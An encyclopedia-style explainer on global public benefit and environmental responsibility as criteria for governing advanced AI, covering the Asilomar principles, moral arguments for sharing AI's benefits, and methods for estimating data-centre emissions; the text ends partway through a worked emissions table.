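# Global public benefit and environmental responsibility as criteria for governing advanced AI

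## What do global public benefit and environmental responsibility mean as criteria for AI?

Global public benefit and environmental responsibility are standards people invoke in debates about how the world should govern advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Global public benefit means gains that reach people in all countries, including those who did not build, fund or buy the technology. Environmental responsibility means the duty to measure, limit and answer for the environmental harm caused by building and running AI. Either standard becomes a criterion when someone uses it to justify, permit, rank or refuse a decision. Both are easy to endorse as goals, but they bind nobody until someone turns them into rules, which requires settling questions the goals leave open.

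### Advanced AI and what there is to govern

Advanced AI covers the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, their successors, and the research that produces them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines it almost identically, as systems that are "highly capable and general purpose". A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Its developers run huge numbers of examples through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, rather than writing instructions for each task. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. These strengths are the model's "weights", and anyone who has the file of weights can copy it.

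The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers collect and clean data, then "pre-train" the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it for particular uses, build it into a product, release it, and continue to monitor and update it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few companies try. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, is cheaper, but it requires the stronger model to exist already, so it spreads capability without advancing it. The companies that build leading systems expect to sell them. States back these companies partly for geopolitical advantage, and Ho and colleagues warn that the same prospect makes states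 reluctant to regulate.

Governing AI can mean acting at any of these stages. An authority might fund or forbid a line of research, require a licence for large training runs, or decide whether a developer may publish a model's weights, which nobody can withdraw afterwards. It might also restrict particular uses, such as surveillance, or decide where a data centre goes and what powers it. Each of the two criteria is easier to apply at some stages than at others. An official can estimate much of the environmental harm of a training run in advance, from the site plan and the power contract. The benefit mostly arrives later, through release and use, so the official may have little evidence of it beyond a promise when making the decision.

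### Public goods, externalities and benefit sharing

A street lamp is a public good. It lights the pavement for one walker without leaving less light for the next, and nobody can easily keep a particular walker in the dark. Economists call these two properties non-rivalry and non-excludability. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort goods by whether they have both, one or neither:

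| | People can be shut out | Nobody can easily be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **One person's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: an academic journal | Public good: a stable climate |

Markets tend to supply too little of a public good, because each beneficiary can wait for somebody else to pay.

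"Public good" in this sense differs from "good for the public", though people often confuse the two when arguing about AI. A subscription chatbot may do a great deal of good, but it is closer to a club good because the company can cut off any customer. Blomquist and colleagues find the clearest public goods in knowledge about how to make AI safe. The chips, research money and specialists that produce this knowledge, however, are rivalrous and excludable. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) urges societies to manage transformative AI as a global public good. This is best read as a policy recommendation, because the phrase would be wrong as a description of today's commercial systems.

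An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Someone who heats a flat with a wood stove pays for the wood, but the neighbours upstairs breathe the smoke. A data centre's greenhouse gases also affect outsiders, but at a much greater distance. Ho and colleagues apply the term to dangerous AI capabilities too, since a criminal in one country can misuse a model built by a company in another.

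Benefit sharing means arrangements that give outsiders access to a technology, its resources or its proceeds. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of the three-point seat belt, which Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959. Volvo filed an open patent so that rival manufacturers could use the design without paying royalties. For AI, the report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* compares three things a leading country or company could share: the resources for building systems, access to finished systems, or money.

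Sharing benefits can be a trade rather than an act of generosity. Under the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on genetic resources such as plant samples, countries that supply the material receive part of what others gain from it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes this as a payment deal, while acknowledging that the description is crude. If an AI arrangement follows this model, a country with nothing to trade has no claim to the benefits, though it may still have one under a principle of universal benefit.

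### Four jobs for a criterion

An authority can use a criterion in four ways: to justify acting at all, to approve or refuse a project, to rank options, or to limit what people may do in pursuit of other goals. An imagined case shows how much depends on the choice. A company asks a licensing office for permission to train a large model. Training will draw 150 megawatts for 120 days, a total of 432,000 megawatt-hours. Generating the electricity from gas emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so the run will emit about 173,000 tonnes. The cooling water comes from a river that supplies a nearby town and runs low in summer. The company plans to sell the model in rich countries and promises a free tutoring and health service to 60 million people in poor ones.

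**Justification.** Here the office asks only whether it has grounds to examine such runs. The emissions affect people abroad who had no say, which is a reason for some authority above the national level to take an interest. The river is a reason for a local authority to do so. The promised free service raises a different concern, that companies left to themselves may neglect people who cannot pay. These reasons justify a review but don't settle what the office should do with the application, and they would justify a review of a much better or much worse project too.

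To admit or refuse an application, the office needs a threshold. If it refuses every run above 100,000 tonnes, the application fails. If it instead requires free access for at least 50 million people, the application passes. If it applies both tests, the application fails, even if the company promises to serve another 100 million people.

**Ranking.** Now suppose that the grid can take only one new site and a second company wants it. The rival's run would emit 50,000 tonnes and bring free access to 20 million people. To choose between the two, the office needs a rate of exchange between access and emissions, but no threshold. The original application would give 40 million more people access and emit roughly 123,000 more tonnes, which is about 325 more people per extra tonne. It wins if the office thinks giving 325 people access matters more than avoiding a tonne of emissions, and the rival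 wins if the office thinks the reverse. Either choice implies a judgment about this rate, even if the office never states one.

**Limits.** In this last role, the criteria set limits on the run, and the office does not judge whether the run is worthwhile. The company may pursue profit, or a government may pursue prestige, so long as neither takes the town's drinking water. The office licenses the company on condition that it trains outside the dry months or cools its chips some other way. Public benefit can also work as a limit. The office could let the company make money but forbid a contract that gives one government exclusive use of the model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat human rights as a limit when they argue that authorities should restrict uses of AI that put those rights at risk, such as wider surveillance by authoritarian states.

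The same file could justify scrutiny, refusal, a top ranking or a conditional licence, depending on how the criteria are used. Much of the disagreement about both criteria comes from people having different uses in mind. Evidence that data centres add to climate change may be enough to justify regulating them, but to refuse a particular one, an authority also needs a threshold and a reason for setting it there.

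### The Asilomar shared benefit principle

An early and much-cited appeal to benefit as a criterion for AI came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought together AI researchers and industry leaders to see whether they shared a vision for the field. The organisers condensed a long list of published views, surveyed the attendees and revised the draft in small groups. They kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

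Three of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern who should gain from AI. The shared benefit principle says AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". The shared prosperity principle says the wealth AI creates should benefit "all of humanity". The common good principle says developers should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "only" in the service of widely shared ideals and for everyone's benefit. A system that made six billion people better off and two billion worse off could satisfy the shared benefit principle if no alternative would reach more people, but it would not benefit all of humanity. If the system were a superintelligence, the word "only" would make that shortfall a reason not to build it. In terms of the four jobs, "as many people as possible" suits ranking, whereas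 "only" sets a condition of admission.

The institute published reactions the following year, and even people who liked the principle disagreed about what it meant. Conn (2018), in *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who took the principle as a message to whoever develops powerful AI first: "It's not yours." The AI researcher Susan Craw agreed with the principle but applied it to AI technologies as a whole. Read that way, it would be of little use to a licensing office, because almost any single project would pass if other projects served the people it left out. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, wanted to add that people should benefit regardless of what they can afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin had a more basic worry. He argued that counting beneficiaries assumes ethics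 is a matter of adding up good results, which can excuse severe harm to a few. A separate principle on the list partly answers him by calling for AI to be compatible with human dignity and rights, but the drafters did not say which principle prevails when two conflict.

They also did not say what counts as a benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who defend a universal claim on several moral grounds, require material gain, not just the opportunity to gain, and treat both as separate from having a say in how the technology is governed. The Asilomar wording could mean either material gain or the opportunity for it. It also sets no baseline for measuring benefit. A farmer with a free AI weather forecast is better off than she was without one, but perhaps worse off than she would be if her country could build its own.

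Whether a technology's benefits count as broadly shared also depends on the period considered. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recount how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Jan Palfijn made a similar device public in 1723, and doctors widely adopted forceps within a decade. Over two centuries, forceps were a broadly shared benefit, but for the first hundred years they mostly helped one family's business and the patients who could reach it.

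California has since passed a resolution supporting all 23 principles, which the policy database AGORA lists as *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*. Such a resolution expresses the legislature's view and puts no duty on developers. The Future of Life Institute took a stricter position in 2025, when it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do this safely and strong public support for going ahead, but the institute did not make benefit to all of humanity a further condition.

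### The 2025 statement on planetary limits

The environmental appeal has a counterpart in *Within Bounds*, a statement that civil-society groups issued in February 2025, days before governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Five organisations wrote it, including the Green Screen Coalition and the Green Web Foundation. About a hundred groups had signed when the Green Web Foundation announced it, and more than 130 had signed by the time Coding Rights posted it.

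The central request in the Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds* (2025) is that "AI systems be made compatible with our planetary boundaries". Its fifteen demands use environmental responsibility in all four ways. *Within Bounds* asks policymakers to acknowledge AI's true environmental costs, which is a reason to act. It wants data centres to be free of fossil fuels, including diesel for backup generators, as a condition of admission. It sets priorities by ranking schools, hospitals and households ahead of AI where electricity is scarce. It also asks governments for caps or moratoria on data centres' energy demand, a limit that would apply however useful the computing was.

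This is much more specific than anything in the Asilomar list. An inspector could check whether a data centre is "fossil-free" and whether technology companies meet the demand to run their supply chains on 100% renewable energy by 2030. The fossil-free standard is also severe. Data centres ordinarily have diesel backup, so an authority that applied the condition tomorrow would have to refuse most of those now running. The signatories may well intend that as pressure for change, but they give no timetable for existing sites.

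The demands are less clear about which harms count. They cover greenhouse gases, water, land, noise, mining, chip manufacture, discarded hardware and even the treatment of climate protesters, but the signatories do not say how to weigh these against each other. They do not judge energy sources by carbon alone. They call nuclear power largely a "dangerous distraction", because new small reactors will take too long and restarting old plants carries safety risks. A nuclear-powered data centre could therefore have very low emissions and still not meet their requirement of 100% renewable energy.

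The largest gap is that the statement does not assign AI a share of the planetary boundaries. These are scientists' estimates of how far humanity as a whole can disturb the climate, fresh water, living species and other Earth systems before the risk of serious damage rises. Suppose the world emits 120 units of a pollutant and the safe level is 100. AI companies might have to cut their emissions by one sixth, like everybody else. They might have to cut more, since the signatories put hospitals and homes ahead of them. Or they might have to cut less, if their systems help other industries pollute less, though the signatories reject that argument for AI that runs on fossil fuels and helps extract oil and gas. A government that wanted to adopt the cap would have to choose among these answers before it could set a number.

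## Why would everyone in the world have a claim to benefit from advanced AI?

In July 2026, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh set out a moral case for global public benefit. They conclude that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies, including people who had no direct part in creating them. They call this the Central Claim. By an advanced technology they mean one that transforms many areas of life and can create enormous value, as electricity did. They expect AI to qualify, but if its effects turn out to be smaller, the Central Claim may not apply to it.

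Both authors work at Google DeepMind, which would be among the companies with a duty to share. They write that the paper does not necessarily reflect the company's views. Their employment could bias them in either direction. They defend a duty that might cost their employer a lot, yet they accept that a company can sometimes meet it by selling its products widely at affordable prices.

The word "materially" makes the claim demanding, because a person benefits only if she is in a position to use the good or service. A free chatbot therefore does not benefit the two billion people who have no internet access. But a person could benefit without using the AI herself, through a clinic that uses it to read scans or a payment from the profits.

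Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments but do not think any one of them is conclusive. The arguments differ on who has a claim, who must meet it and whether it ever ends, so rules based on different arguments could be quite different.

### Human rights and essential goods

The right to share in science has been part of international human rights since the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948. Article 27(1), as reproduced by the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed the provision because they saw access to science as a condition for economic development. *Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas, 2023) quotes an earlier draft, from December 1945, that went further and would have required states to stop patents and copyrights from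 creating monopolies that shut people out of the benefits of science.

Unlike the Declaration, the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which includes a similar right in Article 15, legally binds the states that ratify it. The United States, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters, has signed but not ratified the Covenant. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), which interprets the Covenant, counts material products such as vaccines, fertilisers and technological instruments among the benefits of science. It also lists ensuring access to the applications of science that are critical to health and other economic and social rights among states' core obligations. These duties fall on governments, however, and a general comment does not let individuals sue AI companies.

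Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a moral argument that does not depend on any agreement between states. They hold that every person has a right to the basics of a decent life, such as food, health care, education and shelter, and that societies can supply these only with the help of technology. If an advanced technology is necessary for meeting someone's basic rights, or is the best feasible way of meeting them, that person has a claim to benefit from it. The claim belongs to anyone whose basic rights are unmet, but this argument does not entitle people to anything beyond the basics.

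Who bears the duty depends on a wider dispute about human rights. Some philosophers think states have these duties to their own residents, and that richer countries or other capable actors take over only when a state fails. Others think everyone has them directly, with some discretion about how to help. An AI company could have duties on the first view because it can do what a failing state cannot, and on the second because it owes its fair share of help like everyone else.

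Few people need AI to secure their rights, which weakens a rights-based claim to its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede this for most current uses, with possible exceptions such as predicting extreme weather. OpenAI, by contrast, compares AI to electricity and clean water in a Semafor opinion piece, *To get AI right, it should be a right*. It proposes that everyone should have a baseline of useful AI, though not unrestricted access to the most advanced systems. OpenAI sells access to AI, so its opinion is weak evidence that people need AI.

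Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply more convincingly that a technology need not be strictly necessary if it is the most practical help available. Mobile phones improved incomes, schooling and public health in poor countries even where institutions had not been reformed. The standard for a decent minimum also rises with what is possible. A government that gave children the schooling of 1900 would not satisfy their right to education today, and if AI makes much better schooling cheap, the right may come to include it. This makes the argument more relevant to AI, but it also means the cap rises as the technology improves.

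### Beneficence

The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good for others, sets no upper limit on how much an AI company should share. In its strictest form, it relies on act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must always do whatever produces the best overall results. An AI company would then act wrongly whenever it could have done more good by sharing more. Critics of the theory object that it is too demanding and allows large gains for some to justify harm to others.

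Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore offer a weaker premise: if you can do something extraordinarily good while giving up little, you ought to do it. Developers of an advanced technology can often do this by spreading its benefits widely, they argue, so it would be wrong not to. The duty falls on whoever controls the technology, and the beneficiaries are all those who could gain, whether poor or well off.

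A developer might object that leading AI systems are very expensive to build and that the people who build them may give years of their lives to the work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost of sharing should be compared with the benefit. Suppose a company could spend $2 billion to bring AI services worth $100 billion to people who would otherwise go without. By their measure this is a minor cost, because it is only 2% of the gain. They acknowledge that the philosopher Richard Miller disagrees. He thinks the absolute burden on each party matters, however much others would gain. On his view, a company that could not survive the loss of $2 billion would have a good case for refusing.

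Judging a sacrifice by the size of the gain brings back much of the problem that the weaker premise was supposed to avoid. If a sacrifice counts as minor whenever the gain is large enough, the makers of a sufficiently useful technology could be required to make almost any sacrifice, which is what critics disliked about act consequentialism. The argument is stronger for inexpensive forms of sharing. Letting another hospital use a finished model costs far less than building one, so a developer could owe that access even on Miller's view.

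A duty to do good also differs from a claim that somebody holds. A rich man may have a duty to give to charity without owing the money to anyone in particular. If he wants to do as much good as he can, he may send all of it to the places in greatest need and none to a rich country like Norway. Beneficence gives developers a strong reason to share widely, but it is a weak basis for saying that every person is entitled to something.

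### Circumstances of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, though neither chose where to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh combine such facts with luck egalitarianism, which holds that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. They add that fortunate people have a responsibility to reduce this unfairness, and that access to powerful technologies strongly affects how well countries and their people do. The fortunate should therefore use advanced AI, among other means, to even out life chances.

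On some accounts this responsibility belongs mainly to states, while on others companies and individuals share it. The claim lasts as long as there is inequality that people did not choose, and it gets stronger as that inequality grows.

If birthplace is the problem, giving poor people money might help them more than a share in AI's benefits, and would let them choose for themselves. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the necessary transfers of wealth are not happening, and that the way a society takes up a technology shapes what its people can do later. These are fair reasons to include AI among the remedies, but they do not show that AI is better than cash. A government with a fixed aid budget would still have to compare the two.

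A deeper disagreement is whether bad luck creates duties at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, the libertarian Robert Nozick thought that a society may force people only to respect one another's negative rights (rights against interference). On that view, a company that keeps all the gains from AI may be ungenerous, but nobody may compel it to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that defenders of the argument may simply have to stand by their position, but point out that in ordinary life most people treat unfairness as a reason to act.

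The argument also covers fewer people than suggested, since it only supports a claim for those who are worse off because of where they were born. A dentist in Zurich who grew up with every advantage has no claim on this basis, so luck alone cannot explain why everyone should benefit.

### The shared stock of knowledge

The three arguments so far depend on what people lack or could gain. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also make two arguments based on what developers have used. One is that modern AI builds on centuries of other people's work, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole. The other is that it relies on today's universities, power grids, trade and online data.

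The historical argument rests on the view that science is a practice people keep up across generations for the common good. One of its norms is that people who use shared knowledge should also contribute to it. AI developers rely heavily on this knowledge, so they should give something back. Usually they could do so by publishing what they learn. Where publication would be dangerous, they could provide useful services instead and put some of their profits into education and health.

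Nozick attacked this kind of reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines that your neighbours, 364 other adults, set up a public address system and assign everyone, including you, a day to entertain the street. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to take it, since you never agreed to the scheme and might prefer a free day to a whole year of broadcasts. He also argues that a person may not throw books into your house and then demand payment. He concludes that people do not owe a "general floating debt" to society for the language and institutions they inherited from earlier strangers.

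Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers do much more than passively receive a benefit. They use public knowledge on an industrial scale to train systems, and they profit from the result. In Nozick's example, developers would be more like a neighbour who records every broadcast and sells the tapes, and who therefore can't complain that others forced the benefit on him.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also suggest that Nozick was concerned only with obligations that others may enforce, which would leave room for an unenforceable duty of fairness. This understates their disagreement with him, because in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he argues separately against enforcement and against the obligation itself. His examples are still a poor match for AI, but part of his objection still applies. The neighbour with the tapes may owe something to the people who made the broadcasts. It is harder to see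 why he would owe anything to a stranger in another city, and past contributors such as Boole can no longer be repaid.

According to the argument from present-day contributions, developers owe something to living people who contribute to AI. Miners dig the minerals for computer hardware, teachers educate future engineers, transport workers keep goods moving, and taxpayers fund public research. Everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back from it, and wages and taxes may not repay all these people fairly. Their claims have no fixed cap, but those who contributed more can claim more.

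A fishing family on a remote island may never have been online and may sell nothing to the outside world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two reasons why people in this sort of position could still have a claim to benefit from advanced AI. One is that humanity may own the earth's natural resources in common, as Thomas Paine believed. The family would then be part-owners of the minerals in every chip and could claim a return on their use. This argument covers everyone, but it will only persuade people who accept common ownership, and the raw minerals presumably account for a small part of an AI system's value.

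Their other answer is practical. Nobody can trace exactly who contributed what to AI, and the contributions came from all over the world, so the best way to avoid leaving contributors unpaid is to make sure everyone benefits. This is sensible policy, since a fund that cannot identify its contributors may do better to pay everybody than to risk missing some. But the fishing family would then be paid because checking is too difficult, rather than because of anything it had contributed. Young children raise the same problem, and the suggestion for them is to invest in the future of the system that produces knowledge.

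### Global economic institutions and the limits of justice

Many philosophers think a country's major institutions must distribute wealth, rights and opportunities fairly, because they organise cooperation, back their rules with force, and shape people's lives whether or not those people agree. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy has the same three features, so it should also meet standards of justice. They think it falls short of even modest ones. About 650 million people go hungry and 150 million children have stunted growth. Some of the economy's rules make matters worse, such as trade terms that protect industries in rich countries and the international practice of letting whoever rules a country sell its natural resources.

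The people this system treats unjustly hold the claim. Wealthy states have the main duty to correct the injustice, but AI companies share it because they profit from the system and can offset some of the harm. The claim has no fixed limit, but it would end if the system became just.

In his 2005 article "The Problem of Global Justice", Thomas Nagel argued that duties of justice do not extend beyond the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), he holds that fellow citizens can demand a justification for inequality because their state imposes its rules on them by force and in their name. No world government imposes rules on humanity in this way. On his view, the gap between a rich Canadian and a poor Malawian may therefore be terrible without being unjust. Nagel does accept humanitarian duties, such as a duty to keep people from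 starving.

The political philosopher John Rawls took a more moderate position. He thought richer peoples must help poorer ones establish decent institutions, but have no duty to narrow the gap in wealth after that.

Several critics answer Nagel by pointing to coercion across borders. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that a poor country cannot realistically refuse the rules of the World Trade Organization, because it would lose access to foreign markets. Arash Abizadeh notes that states use force against noncitizens at their borders. These are real examples of coercion, but they do not fully answer Nagel, who also requires that an institution coerce people in their own name. That requirement looks like the weakest part of his view because, taken literally, it would let a powerful institution avoid the demands of justice by never claiming to act for the people it controls.

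Brian Barry questioned whether trade is enough to make people partners in a shared scheme. He observed that prehistoric peoples exchanged pottery and weapons without becoming one cooperative enterprise. His comparison has less force against an industry whose supply chains span the planet, but it has some force in the case of the fishing family. Many of the philosophers on both sides agree that duties of distributive justice arise only among people who share institutions or practices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Atlantis, whose inhabitants could not demand a fair share of the world's wealth if they suddenly appeared. If the fishing family really does live outside the world economy, it is in much the same position.

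Even if Nagel is right, his view defeats only part of the case for sharing AI's benefits. It rules out the argument from economic institutions and is hard to reconcile with any general duty to equalise life chances across borders. But it allows for a duty to relieve severe deprivation, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote him in support of such a duty. Someone who agrees with Nagel could want rich states and AI companies to use AI against hunger and disease, while denying that comfortable people abroad have any right to a share of the profits.

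### The inventor's right to a return

Opponents can also appeal to what inventors deserve. Article 27(2) of the Universal Declaration protects the "moral and material interests" of those who produce scientific work. Developers invest money and effort and risk failure. If contributions create claims, as the argument from shared knowledge implies, the people who contribute most should receive the most.

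Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept all of this, but they reject the view that inventors may keep the benefits entirely to themselves. To defend a right to do so, a libertarian has to explain how one person, by inventing or enclosing something, can place a duty on everyone else to leave it alone. Self-ownership does not explain this duty, since a machine is not part of anyone's body. The right of creators under human rights law does not explain it either, because the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights distinguishes that right from most of what intellectual property law protects.

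A more practical objection is that generous sharing could discourage investment and so leave poor people without the next useful technology as well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that inventors need a fair return, partly for this reason, but they do not say how large that return should be.

Critics might add that markets already force inventors to share the gains from their work. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American producers had captured only a tiny fraction of the social gains from new technology since 1948, and that most had gone to consumers. If AI follows this pattern, ordinary competition could deliver much of what the Central Claim requires. This is a serious objection, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that markets have already spread some consumer AI products quickly. But gains to American consumers are weak evidence that people who cannot afford a product,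 or have no electricity to run it, will benefit too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone will reach everyone, and they call for investment in infrastructure and for applications designed for neglected regions.

### If extreme poverty ended

One person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day. Suppose that this ended and everyone had the basics of a decent life, while large differences in wealth between countries remained. The five arguments would fare differently:

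| Argument | What the claim depends on | If extreme poverty ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Human rights** | Unmet basic needs | It would lapse, unless the decent minimum rose |
| **Beneficence** | Large gains at small cost | It would survive, but with less force |
| **Circumstances of birth** | Unequal life chances | It would survive |
| **Shared knowledge** | Use of other people's work | It would survive almost unchanged |
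| **Economic institutions** | Unjust global rules | It would depend on the standard of justice |

The argument from beneficence would weaken because help usually matters less to people who already have more. An AI tutor can change the life of a child who has no teacher, but may only slightly improve the marks of a child at a good school. Some philosophers think global justice requires only that everyone has enough, so for them the argument from economic institutions would no longer apply once poverty ended. It would still apply for others, who want fair equality of opportunity worldwide.

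The most widely accepted arguments are therefore those most closely tied to severe need. Even Nagel accepts a duty to prevent starvation. A claim that would still hold in a prosperous world has to rely mainly on the arguments from birthplace and shared knowledge, which are harder to defend against philosophical objections. A government persuaded only by the human rights argument could support a programme that ends once everyone has the basics, whereas one persuaded by the shared knowledge argument would have reason to keep paying out for as long as developers profit.

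Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list some further arguments without developing them, and the one from risk deserves more attention. If building advanced AI endangers everyone, its developers may owe everyone compensation. This argument would apply to the fishing family, who face the danger whether or not they contributed anything, and it would still apply if poverty ended. But it supports compensation for a risk rather than a share in the gains, and people might reasonably prefer that developers not impose the risk at all.

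### Bostrom's common good principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a related standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under his common good principle, developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve moral ideals that many people hold. The principle in the Asilomar list closely resembles Bostrom's.

Bostrom's reasons are partly moral and partly prudential, according to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. He worries that rival projects will neglect safety in a race to finish first. Collaboration would reduce this pressure and would probably also lead to a more equal outcome. The winners may lose less by sharing than they expect, because someone who is already immensely rich gains little from further wealth, though that might change if wealth could one day buy more time to enjoy it. Bostrom also wants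 collaboration to begin early, while nobody knows who will gain most, because promising to share at that stage insures each party against losing.

This reasoning could persuade people who reject all five moral arguments, since it appeals to their own interests. However, the insurance becomes less attractive to whoever gets ahead. A participant in the reading group predicted that everyone would support the principle beforehand but that a party with an advantage would be unlikely to share. People keep a moral entitlement even after one side takes the lead, although the leader then has less selfish reason to respect it.

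The two standards also differ in that Bostrom's restricts the purposes for which anyone may build a superintelligence, while Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim concerns who gains from a technology. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence purely for profit, and a government then taxes the profits heavily enough to benefit everyone. The outcome could satisfy the Central Claim, but the company would have broken Bostrom's principle as he worded it. A company that sincerely tried to serve humanity and failed to reach the poor would satisfy Bostrom's principle but not the Central Claim.

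### Questions the Central Claim leaves open

People can benefit from AI without having any influence over it. A country might receive free AI services for its schools but have no say in what they teach or when the company withdraws them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people may well have a right to a say, but they treat that as a separate question. For many governments, that question is more pressing than the question of benefit. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* reports that countries of the Global Majority, broadly those outside the rich West, put particular weight on controlling AI for their own development.

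International human rights law gives these countries some support. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights interprets the right to science as including a right to take part in decisions about the direction of scientific progress. It notes that the French, Spanish and Russian texts of the 1948 Declaration use words meaning "participate" where the English text has "share". A government could therefore ask for more by relying on the right to science than by relying on the Central Claim.

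The Central Claim also does not specify a method or an amount. Developers could publish their research, offer free services or sell products cheaply. Governments could provide AI through public services, or a fund could distribute part of the profits, as under a proposed "windfall clause". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would base the choice on evidence about what works. They conclude that everyone should receive "something significant" in almost all cases resembling today's world, but two governments could both accept that and still disagree enormously about how much to pay.

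Finally, the Central Claim concerns how the benefits of advanced AI should be distributed if the technology is beneficial. It does not show that anyone should build advanced AI, or build it quickly. Each year of delay postpones the gains, but faster development could bring accidents, misuse and environmental damage. An argument from beneficence for speed would have to count both, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not attempt that calculation. Nor do they say whether a person's losses should be subtracted from her gains. If the fishing family gets a free medical assistant but loses its home to rising seas, to which AI emissions contributed, it has received a material benefit but may still be worse off.

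## How large are the environmental costs of AI, and how are they measured?

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services, used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That was around 1.7% of the world's electricity. AI accounted for roughly a fifth of the data centres' use, perhaps more, and its share is growing quickly. Nobody has a comparable total for advanced AI alone, because developers rarely publish what their systems consume. Researchers have to estimate instead, and they know much less about water, land and mining than about electricity.

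### From electricity to emissions

To estimate the greenhouse gases from an AI system, start with the electricity its computing equipment uses. A data centre also needs power for cooling and other overheads, so multiply by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, every 10 units that reach the computers require another 2 for everything else. Next, multiply by the carbon intensity of the electricity, meaning the greenhouse gas released per kilowatt-hour. Finally, add a share of the embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware and buildings:

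*emissions = (computing energy × PUE × carbon intensity) + share of embodied emissions*

Analysts usually spread embodied emissions evenly over the hardware's lifetime. Suppose making a server caused 5 tonnes of emissions and the server lasts five years. Each year of use is then assigned one tonne, and a training run that occupies the server for 73 days is assigned 200 kilograms. If the owner replaces the server after three years, the same run is assigned about 330 kilograms.

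Embodied emissions, which come from manufacturing the hardware, make up a larger share of the total where electricity is clean. In 2023, Luccioni and colleagues studied BLOOM, a language model trained in France on mostly nuclear power. They attributed about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to the electricity used for the training computation, and about 50 tonnes once they included emissions from idle equipment and manufacturing.

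Outsiders rarely know how much electricity a developer uses. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, therefore estimate emissions from the amount of computation that training requires. They divide the number of operations by the number a chip can perform each second, which gives the chip-time needed, and multiply by the chip's power to get the energy used. They then multiply by the PUE and carbon intensity, with an allowance for restarts and debugging. The number of chips cancels out, since twice as many chips finish in half the time.

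The chips' utilisation rate also cancels out, because the formula assumes that a chip working at half its capacity draws half the power. But chips draw power even while they wait for data, so the method may underestimate the emissions of an inefficient run.

### A worked example

Colossus 2 is a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Its computing equipment can draw about 946 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Colossus 2 ranked first in September 2026, but by November a site in New Carlisle that serves Anthropic and Amazon had overtaken it, at 1,037 megawatts.

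The following calculation is illustrative. It assumes that the site runs at full capacity all year on electricity that emits 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, and it leaves out embodied emissions. A year has 8,760 hours, so the computers use about 8.3 terawatt-hours. A PUE of 1.2 raises this to 9.9, and generating that much electricity emits about 4 million tonnes. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

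| Assumption changed | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| **60% utilisation** | 6.0 | 2.4 |
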